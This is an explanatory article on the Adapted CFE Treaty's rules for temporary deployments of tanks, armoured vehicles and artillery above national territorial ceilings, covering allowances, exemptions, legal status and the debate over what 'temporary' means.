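# Temporary deployments above territorial ceilings in the Adapted CFE Treaty

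## Why the treaty's territorial ceilings needed exceptions

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the heavy weapons that the two alliances could keep between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. On 19 November 1999, the treaty's thirty parties signed an Agreement on Adaptation in Istanbul. The agreement, which never entered into force, would have replaced the limits on alliances with limits on each state's own forces and on the ground weapons present on its territory. It would also have let a state temporarily exceed its territorial limit by a fixed amount to host an exercise or a deployment.

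### What the 1990 treaty limited

The treaty limits five kinds of weapon, together called treaty-limited equipment: tanks, armoured combat vehicles (ACVs, which include armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 ACVs, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Some of the ground equipment had to stay in storage; active units could hold no more than 16,500 of the tanks, for example. No state could own more than about a third of all the equipment in the area. The members of each alliance divided its allotment among themselves, and a state could change its share on 90 days' notice as long as the alliance stayed under its limit.

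The treaty also set limits for four geographical zones, one inside another, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The tightest limits applied at the centre, in Germany, Poland, the Benelux countries and their neighbours. Separate limits covered the flank, meaning the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, from Norway and Iceland down to Turkey and the Caucasus. According to Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, the flank limits were meant to stop equipment withdrawn from Central Europe from piling up at the edges.

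The treaty worked as disarmament. By Lachowski's figures, the parties held 201,005 pieces of treaty-limited equipment in November 1990 and 130,813 five years later. But the treaty's limits were based on a division between two alliances that did not last. The Warsaw Pact dissolved, and eight successor states split the Soviet Union's allotment in 1992. In 1999 the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO, although their equipment still formally counted against the former Warsaw Pact's limits.

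### From alliances to territories

The 1999 agreement gave every state two kinds of limit. A national ceiling is the most equipment a state may own within the treaty's area, wherever in the area it keeps it, and it covers all five categories. A territorial ceiling applies only to tanks, ACVs and artillery. It is the most ground equipment, domestic and foreign together, that may be on a state's territory. Canada and the United States have national ceilings but no territorial ones, because their own territory lies outside the area. That leaves 28 territorial ceilings. Under the new Article V, in OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), the duty to respect them falls on both sides of a deployment: the host must limit what it admits, and the visiting state must limit what it sends. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation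 in Europe, at whose summit the parties signed.)

The 1999 rules divided the treaty area much more finely than the 1990 rules had. Under the 1990 rules, the United States could have moved a tank battalion from Germany to Belgium without changing any total, since both countries lay in the innermost zone. Under the 1999 rules, the same battalion would count against Belgium's ceiling instead of Germany's, and Belgium might have no room left under its ceiling.

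A state's room to host foreign equipment depended on headroom, the gap between the equipment present on its territory and its territorial ceiling. Some states had plenty by design. Germany's territorial ceiling for tanks was 1,260 higher than its national ceiling, so allied tanks could stay there even if Germany kept its full entitlement of tanks at home. Most states had no such margin. Lachowski counts nineteen that set their territorial ceilings equal to their national ones in all three ground categories, which matches the figures in the agreement's two protocols. The nineteen include every former Warsaw Pact member and post-Soviet state in the treaty, along with Denmark, Greece, Iceland, Portugal and Turkey. The nine states that kept a gap had all been in NATO before its 1999 enlargement, and for some of them the gap was tiny, such as Britain's margin of twelve ACVs.

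| State | National ceiling (tanks / ACVs / artillery) | Territorial ceiling (same order) | Room left for foreign equipment if the state keeps its full entitlement at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 / 3,281 / 2,255 | 4,704 / 6,772 / 3,407 | 1,260 / 3,491 / 1,152 |
| Italy | 1,267 / 3,172 / 1,818 | 1,642 / 3,805 / 2,062 | 375 / 633 / 244 |
| Luxembourg | 0 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 174 / 47 | 143 / 174 / 47 |
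| Norway | 170 / 275 / 491 | 170 / 282 / 557 | 0 / 7 / 66 |
| Poland | 1,730 / 2,150 / 1,610 | 1,730 / 2,150 / 1,610 | none |
| Romania | 1,375 / 2,100 / 1,475 | 1,375 / 2,100 / 1,475 | none |
| Iceland | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | none |

Iceland was the extreme case because both its ceilings were zero, so a single allied tank arriving for an exercise would have put it over its limit. Poland mattered most to the negotiators. If it had kept all 1,730 of its permitted tanks at home, no ally could have brought in even one without breaching the ceiling, regardless of the situation on its border.

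Russia wanted the territorial ceilings to be tight. Lachowski describes the equal ceilings as, from Moscow's point of view, an important barrier to NATO ground forces in the new member states and an assurance that enlargement would not add to the weapons already there. Setting the ceilings higher would therefore have taken away part of what the agreement offered Russia.

It is less clear how severe the problem was in practice. Article V caps the equipment actually present, so a state could host foreign equipment if it had fewer weapons on its soil than its ceiling allowed. Lachowski overstates the constraint in writing that the host would have to lower its national limits to match. Most of Europe was well below its entitlements by then. Lachowski puts total holdings in January 2002 at 116,638, against adapted limits of 145,653. The Arms Control Association gives 61,281 pieces for NATO's treaty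 members in January 2007, when their national ceilings under the adapted agreement would have totaled 92,678. These totals include aircraft and helicopters, and they do not show whether there was room in the right country and the right category. Still, many hosts would probably have had some room for a modest allied force, though no guarantee of it. A government that filled its own entitlement, perhaps because it felt threatened, would have left no room for allied help just when it was most likely to want it.

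### The slow way to make room

Under Article V, a state close to its territorial ceiling could seek a permanent increase. Another state had to lower its own territorial ceiling in the same category by the same amount and notify all the parties that it consented. The state seeking the increase then had to give at least 90 days' notice before the new ceiling took effect. If a state lowered its ceiling unilaterally, other states could not claim the difference.

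The treaty also limited how much a state could raise its ceilings in each five-year period between review conferences. A state could add 40 tanks, 60 ACVs and 20 artillery pieces, or 20 percent of its original ceiling, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150 tanks, 250 ACVs and 100 artillery pieces. Twenty percent of Poland's tank ceiling was 346, so Poland could add only the maximum of 150. Slovakia, with a ceiling of 478 tanks, could add 95, and Iceland, with a ceiling of zero, could add 40. Any larger increase needed the consent of all the other parties, any of which could block it by objecting within 60 days. The allowances for the first period would have been smaller still, because Article 31 scaled them down to the time remaining before the next review conference.

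A NATO member outside the flank might not have found it hard to get another state to transfer part of its territorial ceiling. Italy could have given up as many as 375 tanks from its ceiling without cutting its own army's entitlement, and Article V did not prevent such transfers between allies, although flank states could take increases only from each other. The most that Poland could have added to its ceiling over five years was close to the brigade or so that the basic temporary exception would allow.

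Raising a territorial ceiling took three months, a long wait for reinforcements in a crisis and an impractical one for an exercise lasting a few weeks. The higher ceiling would also have stayed in force until it was changed again, so a host that needed room for one season would have gained a standing right to more foreign armour, which was what Russia objected to. In Central Europe, increases were also politically ruled out because Poland and several of its neighbours undertook in 1999 to freeze their territorial ceilings.

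Lachowski calls upward revision of the ceilings "a cumbersome procedure" and says the negotiators accepted temporary deployments as the more expedient alternative, above all for exercises and security crises. He attributes the need for such measures to the rigidity of the new structure, and the comparison with the 1990 zones supports him. Some deployments that would have fit within the limits of a few large zones will exceed the 28 separate ceilings, most of which leave no room for visiting forces.

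He also draws the arrangement as a stack of layers. At the bottom are a state's holdings, the equipment it actually has. Above them is some unused space, then the national ceiling, then the increase that the state may obtain between review conferences. Next come foreign forces stationed in the country, then the headroom, then the territorial ceiling, which must equal or exceed the national ceiling. Above the territorial ceiling is its own permitted increase, the slow one just described, and above that are temporary deployments. At the top are weapons in transit and weapons on peace operations under the United Nations or the OSCE, neither of which count against the territorial ceiling.

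The drawing fits Germany better than Poland. Germany's territorial ceiling is well above its national ceiling, which leaves room for stationed foreign forces. Poland's two ceilings are equal, so foreign forces have to fit into whatever space Poland's own army has left. The drawing also simplifies by treating all of a state's holdings as if they were at home, though some may be abroad. A British tank in Germany counts against Britain's national ceiling and Germany's territorial one.

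### Legal status from 1999 to 2026

Article 31 of the agreement required all thirty signatories to ratify it before it could enter into force. Three completed the process: Belarus in 2000, Kazakhstan in 2003 and Russia in 2004, according to *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Overheid.nl treaty database entry kept by the Netherlands, which holds the treaty's documents as its depositary. Ukraine also ratified but, as NTI notes, never deposited the document. The NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept its pledges to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, which it did not do to their satisfaction. In October 2026, the Overheid.nl fields for entry into force and provisional application were still blank.

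The territorial ceilings and the rules for exceeding them therefore never became legally binding, though governments used some of the new numbers as a political standard, notably for Russian forces on the flank. The 1990 treaty remained the law in force, even though one of the two alliances it was based on no longer existed.

In July 2007, Russia gave notice that it would suspend its participation in the original CFE Treaty from 12 December 2007. The United States, Canada and several others objected that the treaty has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia replied that the right to withdraw includes the lesser right to suspend. In November 2011, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, among others, stopped sending Russia data and stopped accepting its inspections, but they continued to observe the numerical limits. Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and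 left the treaty on 7 November 2023.

On that day NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands suspended it on 7 December 2023, the date NTI and the Arms Control Association give for the suspension as a whole, but the notes collected in Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* show that other members suspended on different dates. Bulgaria did so immediately, on 7 November 2023, Romania on 14 December, Belgium and Canada on 7 February 2024, Germany and Turkey on 8 April, and Poland on 23 May. Spain was the last of the 22 NATO parties to give notice, on 1 July 2024, with effect three months later. Several members, including France and the United States, wrote that they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could one day resume.

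*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) includes the removal of restrictions affecting "planning, deployments, and exercises" among the reasons for the suspension. Those restrictions came from the original treaty, but the 1999 negotiators wrote their exception for two of the same activities, deployments and exercises.

States outside NATO also suspended the treaty: Georgia in November 2023, Belarus and Moldova in 2024, and Kazakhstan most recently, by a note of 2 December 2025. By August 2026 the Overheid.nl record contained no suspension by Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine, so the treaty formally still applies among those three. A revival does not look close. On 5 December 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) quoted Yulia Zhdanova, who heads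 Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna. She said talks with the West on conventional arms are not viable until the parties deal with the root causes of the present security crisis.

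## How much extra equipment was allowed, and where

Under Article VII of the adapted treaty, a state could temporarily host equipment above its territorial ceiling, up to one of two limits. A basic temporary deployment could be up to 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces above the ceiling. In "exceptional circumstances", most states could host an exceptional temporary deployment of up to three times as much, or 459 tanks, 723 ACVs and 420 artillery pieces above the ceiling. Both limits are totals, so a host that already had 153 extra tanks could take another 306 under the exceptional limit.

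### What counted towards the total

Tanks, ACVs and artillery each had a separate limit, and a host could not exchange part of its tank allowance for more artillery. Under Article VII, the limits applied to the total excess on the host's territory, regardless of how many countries sent forces. Exercises and deployments drew on the same allowance. If a country was hosting 100 extra tanks for a deployment, an exercise could add only 53 more before the country reached the basic limit.

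The treaty is inconsistent about when a basic deployment becomes an exceptional one. Under Article VII, the depositary must call a conference of the parties when a deployment exceeds the ceiling by more than 153 tanks, 241 ACVs "and" 140 artillery pieces. Article XXI has the same rule with "or". A deployment of 200 extra tanks and no extra artillery would trigger the conference under Article XXI, but not under a literal reading of Article VII. The "or" version is more plausible, because the limits apply to each category separately and Article VII itself has "or" in its rule for exercises that coincide with deployments.

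It is also unclear whether an exercise on its own could reach the exceptional size. Article VII limits exercises by reference to the deployment figures, which include both sizes. But governments plan exercises months ahead, so they are hard to describe as exceptional circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *CFE Parties Outline Adapted Treaty; Limits to Allow NATO Growth*, an account of the preliminary agreement of 30 March 1999, links exercises to the basic allowance and crises to the exceptional one. The negotiators probably intended this, though they did not state it explicitly in the final text.

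The basic allowance was roughly the equipment of a brigade, according to Lachowski and to *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, by the arms control researchers Dunay and Zellner. Descriptions of the exceptional allowance vary more. Lachowski calls it "up to three brigades, or two NATO-type divisions". Dunay and Zellner put it at roughly two divisions, as does Boese's *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*.

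Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a division usually has about three brigades. "Three brigades" seems to come from simple multiplication, since 459 tanks is three times the 153 allowed for one brigade. "Two divisions" makes more sense as a comparison of equipment totals, because half of the exceptional allowance is about 230 tanks, 360 ACVs and 210 artillery pieces, a plausible amount for a heavy division. The descriptions probably differ because the basic allowance was generous for a single brigade, particularly in artillery. Few brigades have close to 140 heavy guns, mortars and rocket launchers. The allowance in Article VII is measured only in pieces of equipment, so a host could have used it for one large formation or for a collection of battalions from several allies.

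### Which states could go above the basic allowance

Article VII gives both allowances to every state with a territorial ceiling, "unless otherwise set forth" in the Protocol on Territorial Ceilings. Footnotes to that protocol's table limit ten states on the flank to the basic allowance: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Romania and Turkey. In a statement attached to the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999), Moldova also renounced the right to receive any temporary deployment, because its constitution prohibits foreign forces on its territory.

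The other eighteen states could host the exceptional allowance: Belarus, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Slovakia, Spain, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. (The table in Lachowski marks Hungary as limited to the basic allowance, but this is a misprint. The treaty's footnote gives Hungary the exceptional one, and Hungary expressly reserved its right to it in 1999.)

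Both rules applied to Russia and Ukraine. Each could host an exceptional deployment above the ceiling for its whole territory, but could exceed its territorial subceiling, a lower limit on part of that territory, only by the basic allowance. Russia's subceiling covered most of its northern and southern flank districts, where it had no temporary allowance for ACVs. Ukraine's covered the Odessa oblast, a province on the Black Sea.

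### Who decided that circumstances were exceptional

The agreement does not define "exceptional circumstances". Article VII does not mention an attack, a threat or a crisis, and no outside body had to confirm that one existed. The host and the visiting state decided whether the circumstances were exceptional, because the host had to consent to any foreign equipment on its soil and the visiting state chose whether to send it.

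Within seven days of the notice of an exceptional deployment, the depositary had to convene a conference at which the host and the sender would "explain the nature of the circumstances" to the other parties. The agreement gives that conference no power to approve or end the deployment. The treaty uses the phrase "exceptional circumstances" again in its rule on extraordinary conferences, which any state may request if it "considers that" such circumstances have arisen. As with deployments, the state invoking the phrase judges whether it applies.

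The treaty's controls on temporary deployments were much looser than those on permanent increases. Any other party could have blocked Poland from raising its tank ceiling by 151 in one five-year period, but Poland could have temporarily hosted 459 tanks above the ceiling with only the sender's consent.

In NATO's *Statement On CFE* (1998), its 16 members and the three states about to join promised that exceptional deployments would not be "routine" and said they did not expect to need them often. These were political promises about the "current and foreseeable security environment", so they would have been weakest in the crises for which governments wanted the exceptional allowance.

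### Whose equipment could make up the excess

A state's national ceiling could never be higher than its territorial ceiling, so a state that respected its national ceiling could not exceed its territorial ceiling with its own equipment alone. Poland, for example, was allowed 1,730 tanks of its own, so any tanks in Poland beyond that number had to be foreign. For this reason, Article VII gives states a right to "host" exercises and deployments above their territorial ceilings, but does not mention conducting them.

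However, the visiting force could be larger than the allowance because it could also fill any unused room below the ceiling. In each category, a state could host foreign equipment up to its territorial ceiling, minus its own equipment at home, plus the allowance. If Poland had kept 1,500 of its own tanks at home, its allies could have brought in 230 without exceeding the ceiling and another 459 under the exceptional allowance, or 689 in all.

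In its 1998 statement, NATO undertook to use all the room under a territorial ceiling before exceeding it. For a single host, this promise does little to change how much equipment is allowed, because equipment on a territory cannot exceed the ceiling until it has filled the room beneath it.

The subceilings worked differently because they covered only part of a country. Russia could own 6,350 tanks in the treaty area but have only 1,300 in its restricted flank districts, so it could exceed the subceiling by moving its own tanks from elsewhere in Russia. Ukraine could do the same in the Odessa oblast, where the limit was 400 tanks out of a national ceiling of 4,080. Article VII therefore lets states with subceilings "conduct or host" exercises and deployments there. Under the basic allowance, Russia could temporarily have had 1,453 tanks in its flank districts, and Ukraine 553 in Odessa.

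Outside those areas, Russia could mass its own forces without using any allowance. The Kaliningrad oblast, a detached piece of Russia that borders Poland, had no subceiling. Moving 459 Russian tanks there from the Moscow region would have left the total on Russian territory unchanged, while moving 459 American tanks from Germany to Poland would have counted in full against Poland's ceiling. In a statement attached to the OSCE Final Act, Russia promised "due restraint" in Kaliningrad and the Pskov oblast, which borders Estonia and Latvia, but gave no number.

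### Fixed amounts and unequal ceilings

The allowances were the same size for large and small states, although their ceilings differed enormously. The table shows the effect for tanks.

| Territory | Tank ceiling | Largest temporary excess | Excess as a share of the ceiling | Most tanks allowed at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (whole territory) | 6,350 | 459 | 7% | 6,809 |
| Germany | 4,704 | 459 | 10% | 5,163 |
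| Poland | 1,730 | 459 | 27% | 2,189 |
| Hungary | 835 | 459 | 55% | 1,294 |
| Slovakia | 478 | 459 | 96% | 937 |
| Luxembourg | 143 | 459 | 321% | 602 |
| Kazakhstan | 50 | 459 | 918% | 509 |
| Turkey | 2,795 | 153 | 5% | 2,948 |
| Romania | 1,375 | 153 | 11% | 1,528 |
| Russian flank subceiling | 1,300 | 153 | 12% | 1,453 |
| Odessa oblast subceiling | 400 | 153 | 38% | 553 |
| Georgia | 220 | 153 | 70% | 373 |
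| Norway | 170 | 153 | 90% | 323 |
| Iceland | 0 | 153 | – | 153 |

The allowance was small relative to the ceilings of Germany or Turkey, but Kazakhstan could have hosted nine times its tank ceiling in extra tanks. Even the basic allowance would have let Georgia host 241 extra ACVs, more than its ceiling of 220. Because of the flank rule, Romania's temporary allowance was only a third of Poland's, although its tank ceiling was about four-fifths as large.

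One practical argument for fixed amounts is that the force needed for an exercise or a crisis depends on the task, and a visiting brigade has the same number of tanks in Slovakia as in Germany. A uniform allowance of 10 percent would have given Germany 470 extra tanks, Slovakia 48, Kazakhstan five and Iceland none, making it least useful to the states with the smallest armies. But fixed amounts made it harder for a worried neighbour to judge from a small state's ceiling how much armour might be there in a crisis.

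A state could lower its ceiling without losing any of its allowance for temporary deployments. Slovakia pledged in 1999 to cut its tank ceiling to 323 by the end of 2003 but reserved the right to host 459 tanks above it, so the possible excess would have been larger than the ceiling itself.

### No limit on simultaneous use

Article VII limits the excess on each territory but not the number of territories that may be above their ceilings at once. The Arms Control Association's account of the March 1999 agreement reported that the parties would permit simultaneous exceptional deployments. According to Dunay and Zellner, the United States had wanted such deployments to be possible in every country at the same time.

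The 1999 agreement was more permissive about temporary deployments than the 1990 treaty it adapted. The 1990 treaty allowed a whole alliance to temporarily exceed its limits on the flank by up to 459 tanks, 723 armoured vehicles and 420 artillery pieces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The 1999 agreement allowed the same excess in each of eighteen host countries.

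The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia reserved the right to exceptional deployments in their 1999 statements. If all four had used it at the same time, they could have hosted 1,836 tanks, 2,892 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces above their ceilings. Dunay and Zellner report that in July 1998, during the treaty talks, a Russian admiral, Kuznetsov, put the possible increase in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland at 1,799 tanks, 4,142 ACVs and 2,142 artillery pieces. He too assumed that several neighbouring states would use their full allowances together, but he also counted headroom and permanent increases in the ceilings, so his figures are not directly comparable.

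NATO again responded with a political commitment, saying in its 1998 statement that it would "seek to prevent any potentially threatening broader or concurrent build-up". It did not specify how many host countries or weapons would make a build-up threatening, and the negotiators did not turn the promise into a treaty rule.

Only the national ceilings legally limited simultaneous use of the allowances, by restricting what the senders could bring. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks, 24 too few to fill all four Central European allowances alone. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999) gives American holdings in Europe at the time as 846 tanks, 1,704 ACVs and 558 artillery pieces. Those tanks would not quite have filled the allowances of two hosts, and the United States would have had to ship nearly a thousand more across the Atlantic to reach its ceiling. The national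 ceilings hardly constrained NATO as a whole. Its 19 members had 16,540 tanks in the treaty area at the start of 1999, about nine times the number that the four hosts could have taken.

The national ceilings prevented all countries from exceeding their territorial ceilings at the same time. The thirty parties' national ceilings add up to 35,574 tanks, and the 28 territorial ceilings add up to 36,217. Even if every state had owned all the tanks it was allowed and kept them in the treaty area, the total would have been 643 below the combined territorial ceilings. The national total is also lower for ACVs and artillery. Any excess in one country therefore left at least as much unused room in others. The allowances could not raise the total amount of armour permitted in Europe, but they let allies move a good deal of it into a few neighbouring countries at the same time.

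## How long "temporary" could last, and which movements were exempt

The adapted treaty put exact limits on the size of a temporary deployment but none on its length. Article VII lets a state exceed its territorial ceiling "on a temporary basis", but the treaty does not define "temporary", as the Arms Control Association notes. A deployment could therefore continue for as long as the host and the visiting state wanted, provided they stayed within the size limit and kept reporting the deployment. The treaty does set firm deadlines elsewhere. For example, Article X requires a state that removes tanks from a permanent storage site to return them within 42 days, unless they were removed for an industrial rebuild.

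### Attempts to define the term

In July 1997 the parties still expected to negotiate a definition of "temporary". They agreed on the outline of the new system in the Joint Consultative Group, their standing body in Vienna for discussing compliance and interpretation. *Decision Adopted by the States Parties* (1997) describes territorial ceilings as limits on the equipment permitted "on a permanent basis" and allows states to exceed them temporarily for exercises and deployments. It leaves "definitions", numerical limits and verification for later talks. NATO's proposal of June 1998 included numerical limits but no definition. Dunay and Zellner write that the term "is not meant to be defined", and the final treaty does not define it either.

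The United States had already said how long "temporary" could last, in a dispute about Russia. In 1996 the parties had relaxed the flank limits and encouraged Russia to use temporary deployments outside its territory as one way of meeting them. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were worried about Russian deployments, according to the Arms Control Association's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*, and in May 1997 the US Senate responded by attaching conditions to its approval of the 1996 agreement. To satisfy Condition 11, President Clinton certified in a message released by the White House (1997) that the United States had told all the other parties that it interpreted "temporary deployment" to mean a stay of "days or weeks or, at most, several months, but not years". The United States also promised to reject any attempt to use the term to justify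 a permanent deployment. Clinton had already met the condition when he complained to the Senate, in a separate White House (1997) message, that it and several others purported to direct powers that belonged exclusively to the president.

The American interpretation applied to the 1990 treaty and did not bind the other parties. In 1998, when the United States was pressing for more freedom to reinforce its allies, NATO proposed the new rules without any such limit. The most likely explanation is that Washington was thinking of Russian troops in neighbouring states in 1997 and of its own troops in Central Europe a year later.

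The 1999 Protocol on Information Exchange requires any state using the provision to declare the purpose and intended duration of the deployment, which was one of the American aims in 1997. But the duration is only an estimate, and the protocol attaches no consequence to exceeding it.

Another clause of the same protocol suggests that the negotiators foresaw stays of more than a year. It exempts the parties from some periodic updates on an excess within the basic allowance if they declare the visiting equipment at its "temporary location" in the annual information exchange "and thereafter in each annual information exchange". Those words would have little purpose if every deployment had to end within several months. They are hard to reconcile with the American reading of 1997, at least for deployments of the basic size.

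Russia's objections were mostly about numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Parties Aim to Complete CFE by November 1999* (1998) reports that Moscow wanted quantitative limits instead of NATO's reassurances, and Dunay and Zellner describe Russian counter-offers on the size of deployments. By the time the Russian parliament approved the agreement in 2004, it was also worried about repeated use. Its statement, reproduced by Overheid.nl, lists the "simultaneous or subsequent use" of temporary deployments in ways inconsistent with the agreement's goals among the developments that might lead Russia to take measures affecting the treaty. "Subsequent" probably means one deployment after another. The statement does not give a number of days either.

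In its 1998 statement, NATO promised that it would not be alliance policy to use temporary deployments for the permanent stationing of combat forces. NATO also promised to fit the "size, structure and composition" of a crisis deployment to the situation, but this promise did not mention duration.

The word "temporary" still had some legal force, because a host could hardly have claimed to be using Article VII if it announced that a foreign garrison above its ceiling was permanent. It would have been much harder to challenge a host that kept calling the garrison temporary. The Joint Consultative Group could discuss the matter, but it decides by consensus, so the host or the sender could have blocked a ruling against itself.

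### When an exercise became a deployment

The only time threshold in Article VII applies to exercises. If an exercise, or a series of successive exercises, exceeds a territorial ceiling for more than 42 days, the parties must then treat it as a temporary deployment for as long as the excess continues. The visiting force does not have to leave at that point, but the host must give notice of the purpose and estimated duration of the excess, and the reporting rules for deployments replace those for exercises.

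Suppose Poland hosts two 30-day exercises back to back, and both keep it above its tank ceiling. The excess lasts 60 continuous days. The first 42 count as an exercise and the last 18 as a temporary deployment. As intended, the host cannot restart the 42-day count by calling the second month a separate exercise.

The result is less certain when there is a gap between the exercises. If the first exercise ends on day 30 and the second begins on day 36 and lasts another 30 days, the ceiling is exceeded for 60 days in total but never for more than 30 in a row. The better reading is that the 42 days have to be continuous. Article VII applies the new category only while the ceiling "continues to be exceeded", and the protocol requires the extra notice when a ceiling is to "remain exceeded" for more than 42 days. The phrase "successive military exercises" could mean that separate periods should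 be added together, but that would require a rule on how far back to count, and the treaty has none. Without one, a 30-day exercise held every summer would become a deployment in its second year.

| Pattern of exercises | Total days above the ceiling | Becomes a deployment if the 42 days must be continuous | Becomes a deployment if separate periods add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 30 days, no gap | 60 | Day 43 | Day 43 |
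| Two of 30 days, five-day gap | 60 | Never | Day 48 |
| 42 days above the ceiling, one day below, repeated for a year | 357 | Never | Day 44 |

The treaty sets no minimum length for the gap. The whole visiting force would not have to leave during it, since the excess ends once the total on the territory falls to the ceiling. If Poland had 1,500 of its own tanks at home and 300 allied ones on exercise, it would be 70 above its ceiling of 1,730. Sending 70 tanks over the German border for a day would end the excess, and the other 230 allied tanks could stay.

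This loophole matters less than it seems, because a government that wanted to keep forces in place for a year could have called the visit a temporary deployment from the start. Splitting a long stay into exercises would have avoided some periodic reports and, for a large excess, a conference of all the parties. But the host would have had to announce each exercise 42 days ahead, which would have made the pattern visible to everyone.

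The shared allowance probably did more to discourage long stays. Exercises and deployments counted against the same total, so equipment that stayed for years used up allowance that the host might want for something else. If Norway used its whole tank allowance on a standing deployment, it could not hold an exercise that took it further above its tank ceiling until the deployment shrank or ended. Poland had a larger allowance, but if an exercise and a deployment together took it past the basic figures, any party could ask for a conference. The allowance did not renew each year for either country.

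### Transit and peace operations

Equipment in transit or on a recognised peace operation was exempt from the territorial ceiling and did not count against the temporary allowance. A country could lawfully have been 459 tanks above its ceiling while a column passed through and a United Nations force operated elsewhere in the country. The treaty therefore set no single upper limit on the armour in a country on a given day.

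Transit had the stricter time limits. Under Article V, equipment could spend up to 21 days in any one country along the route and 42 days in all of them together. An American brigade going overland from Germany to Romania might cross the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. It could spend two weeks in each, but if it used the full 21 days in both the Czech Republic and Slovakia, it would have no time left for Hungary. Without the transit exemption, the brigade could have broken the ceiling of all three countries, since none of them had set its territorial ceiling above its national one.

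The same 21-day limit applied to the areas with subceilings, so Russia could move its own tanks through its restricted southern districts on the way to another country without counting them against the subceilings.

Forces in transit to a destination inside the treaty area had to fit under the final host's territorial ceiling or within its temporary allowance. If the destination was outside the area, the treaty set no limit on numbers. Lachowski expected the agreement's flexibility to keep the ceilings from interfering with missions that NATO or the European Union led beyond Europe, and unlimited transit would have helped with that. Equipment that both came from and was going outside the area, such as American tanks shipped through a German port to the Middle East, was completely exempt if it spent no more than seven days there, and did not count even against the sender's national ceiling.

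The treaty made it difficult for a government to keep a large force near a border for long by claiming it was in transit to a distant destination. The sender had to name the countries on the route and the expected duration in each, and the countries it crossed had to report the numbers too. If the destination was inside the area, the receiving state also had to confirm the force's arrival. Any party could ask for an explanation in the Joint Consultative Group, and the states involved had seven days to respond. After 21 days in one country, the exemption ended and the equipment counted in full.

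The rules still had weaknesses. Article V does not require a force in transit to keep moving, and it sets no waiting period before the same equipment may cross the same country again. The permitted three weeks is also a long time in a crisis, and an explanation that took seven days would use up a third of it. A force bound for a place outside the area could be as large as the sender's national ceiling allowed. The time limits protected much better against a disguised base than against a disguised build-up for an attack.

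Article V exempted equipment from territorial ceilings if it was present for an operation "in support of peace" under a resolution or decision of the UN Security Council or the OSCE. There was no fixed time limit, but the length of the deployment had to be consistent with that resolution or decision. The equipment still counted against the sender's national ceiling, so a government could not use a peace operation to own more tanks in Europe than the treaty allowed.

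To be exempt, a peace operation needed a mandate from the UN Security Council or the OSCE, so a state or alliance could not qualify by calling its own intervention a peace operation. Russia, the United States, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the OSCE takes decisions by consensus. Dunay and Zellner cite NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo as a use of force without a UN mandate. Any extra tanks a treaty party hosted for an operation of that kind would have had to fit within its ceiling or the allowances in Article VII.

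An outside mandate limited duration less effectively. If the Security Council approved an operation without an end date, the exemption would last until the Council ended the mandate, which a single permanent member could veto. The treaty also does not specify what should happen if governments disagree about whether a unit is carrying out the mandate or is merely in the same country. Other parties could raise the question in Vienna, but settling it would again require consensus.

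### The argument over a time limit

NATO argued for flexibility because governments cannot predict crises and need to be able to manage them within the treaty. The length of a crisis is as hard to predict as its size. A host asking for help in the first week does not know whether it will need that help for two months or two years. With a fixed deadline, an opponent would also know how long to wait. If the threat remained at the deadline, the host would have to send its allies home or break the treaty. A short deadline might also have encouraged states to seek permanently higher ceilings, which Russia liked less than temporary deployments.

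The objection to leaving "temporary" open-ended is that the ceilings then lose much of their meaning. If Poland had filled its own entitlement and hosted 153 extra tanks for ten years, its neighbours would have faced 1,883 tanks throughout, whatever the legal status of the extra 153. Article VII provides no test for distinguishing such a deployment from a base. Units could also rotate, because the article counts the equipment on the territory, not how long each tank has been there. In 1999 Georgia agreed to grant Russia a basic temporary deployment at two existing Russian bases, which showed how easily the category could cover forces already settled in a country.

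Germany gave more weight to this side of the argument than the United States did. Dunay and Zellner quote the German government's aim of "reliably preventing destabilizing concentrations of armed forces everywhere in Europe". They conclude that the agreement's many exceptions considerably weakened the stabilising effect of the ceilings.

NATO's argument is strong against a deadline that forces troops to leave, but much weaker against a fixed term that the host can renew. The parties could have set a term of six months, close to the American interpretation of 1997, and required the host to justify each extension at a new conference. No ally would have had to withdraw during a crisis, and a deployment could not have become a base by default. Dunay and Zellner's account of the talks mentions no such proposal from either side.

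## Notice, explanation and inspection during an excess

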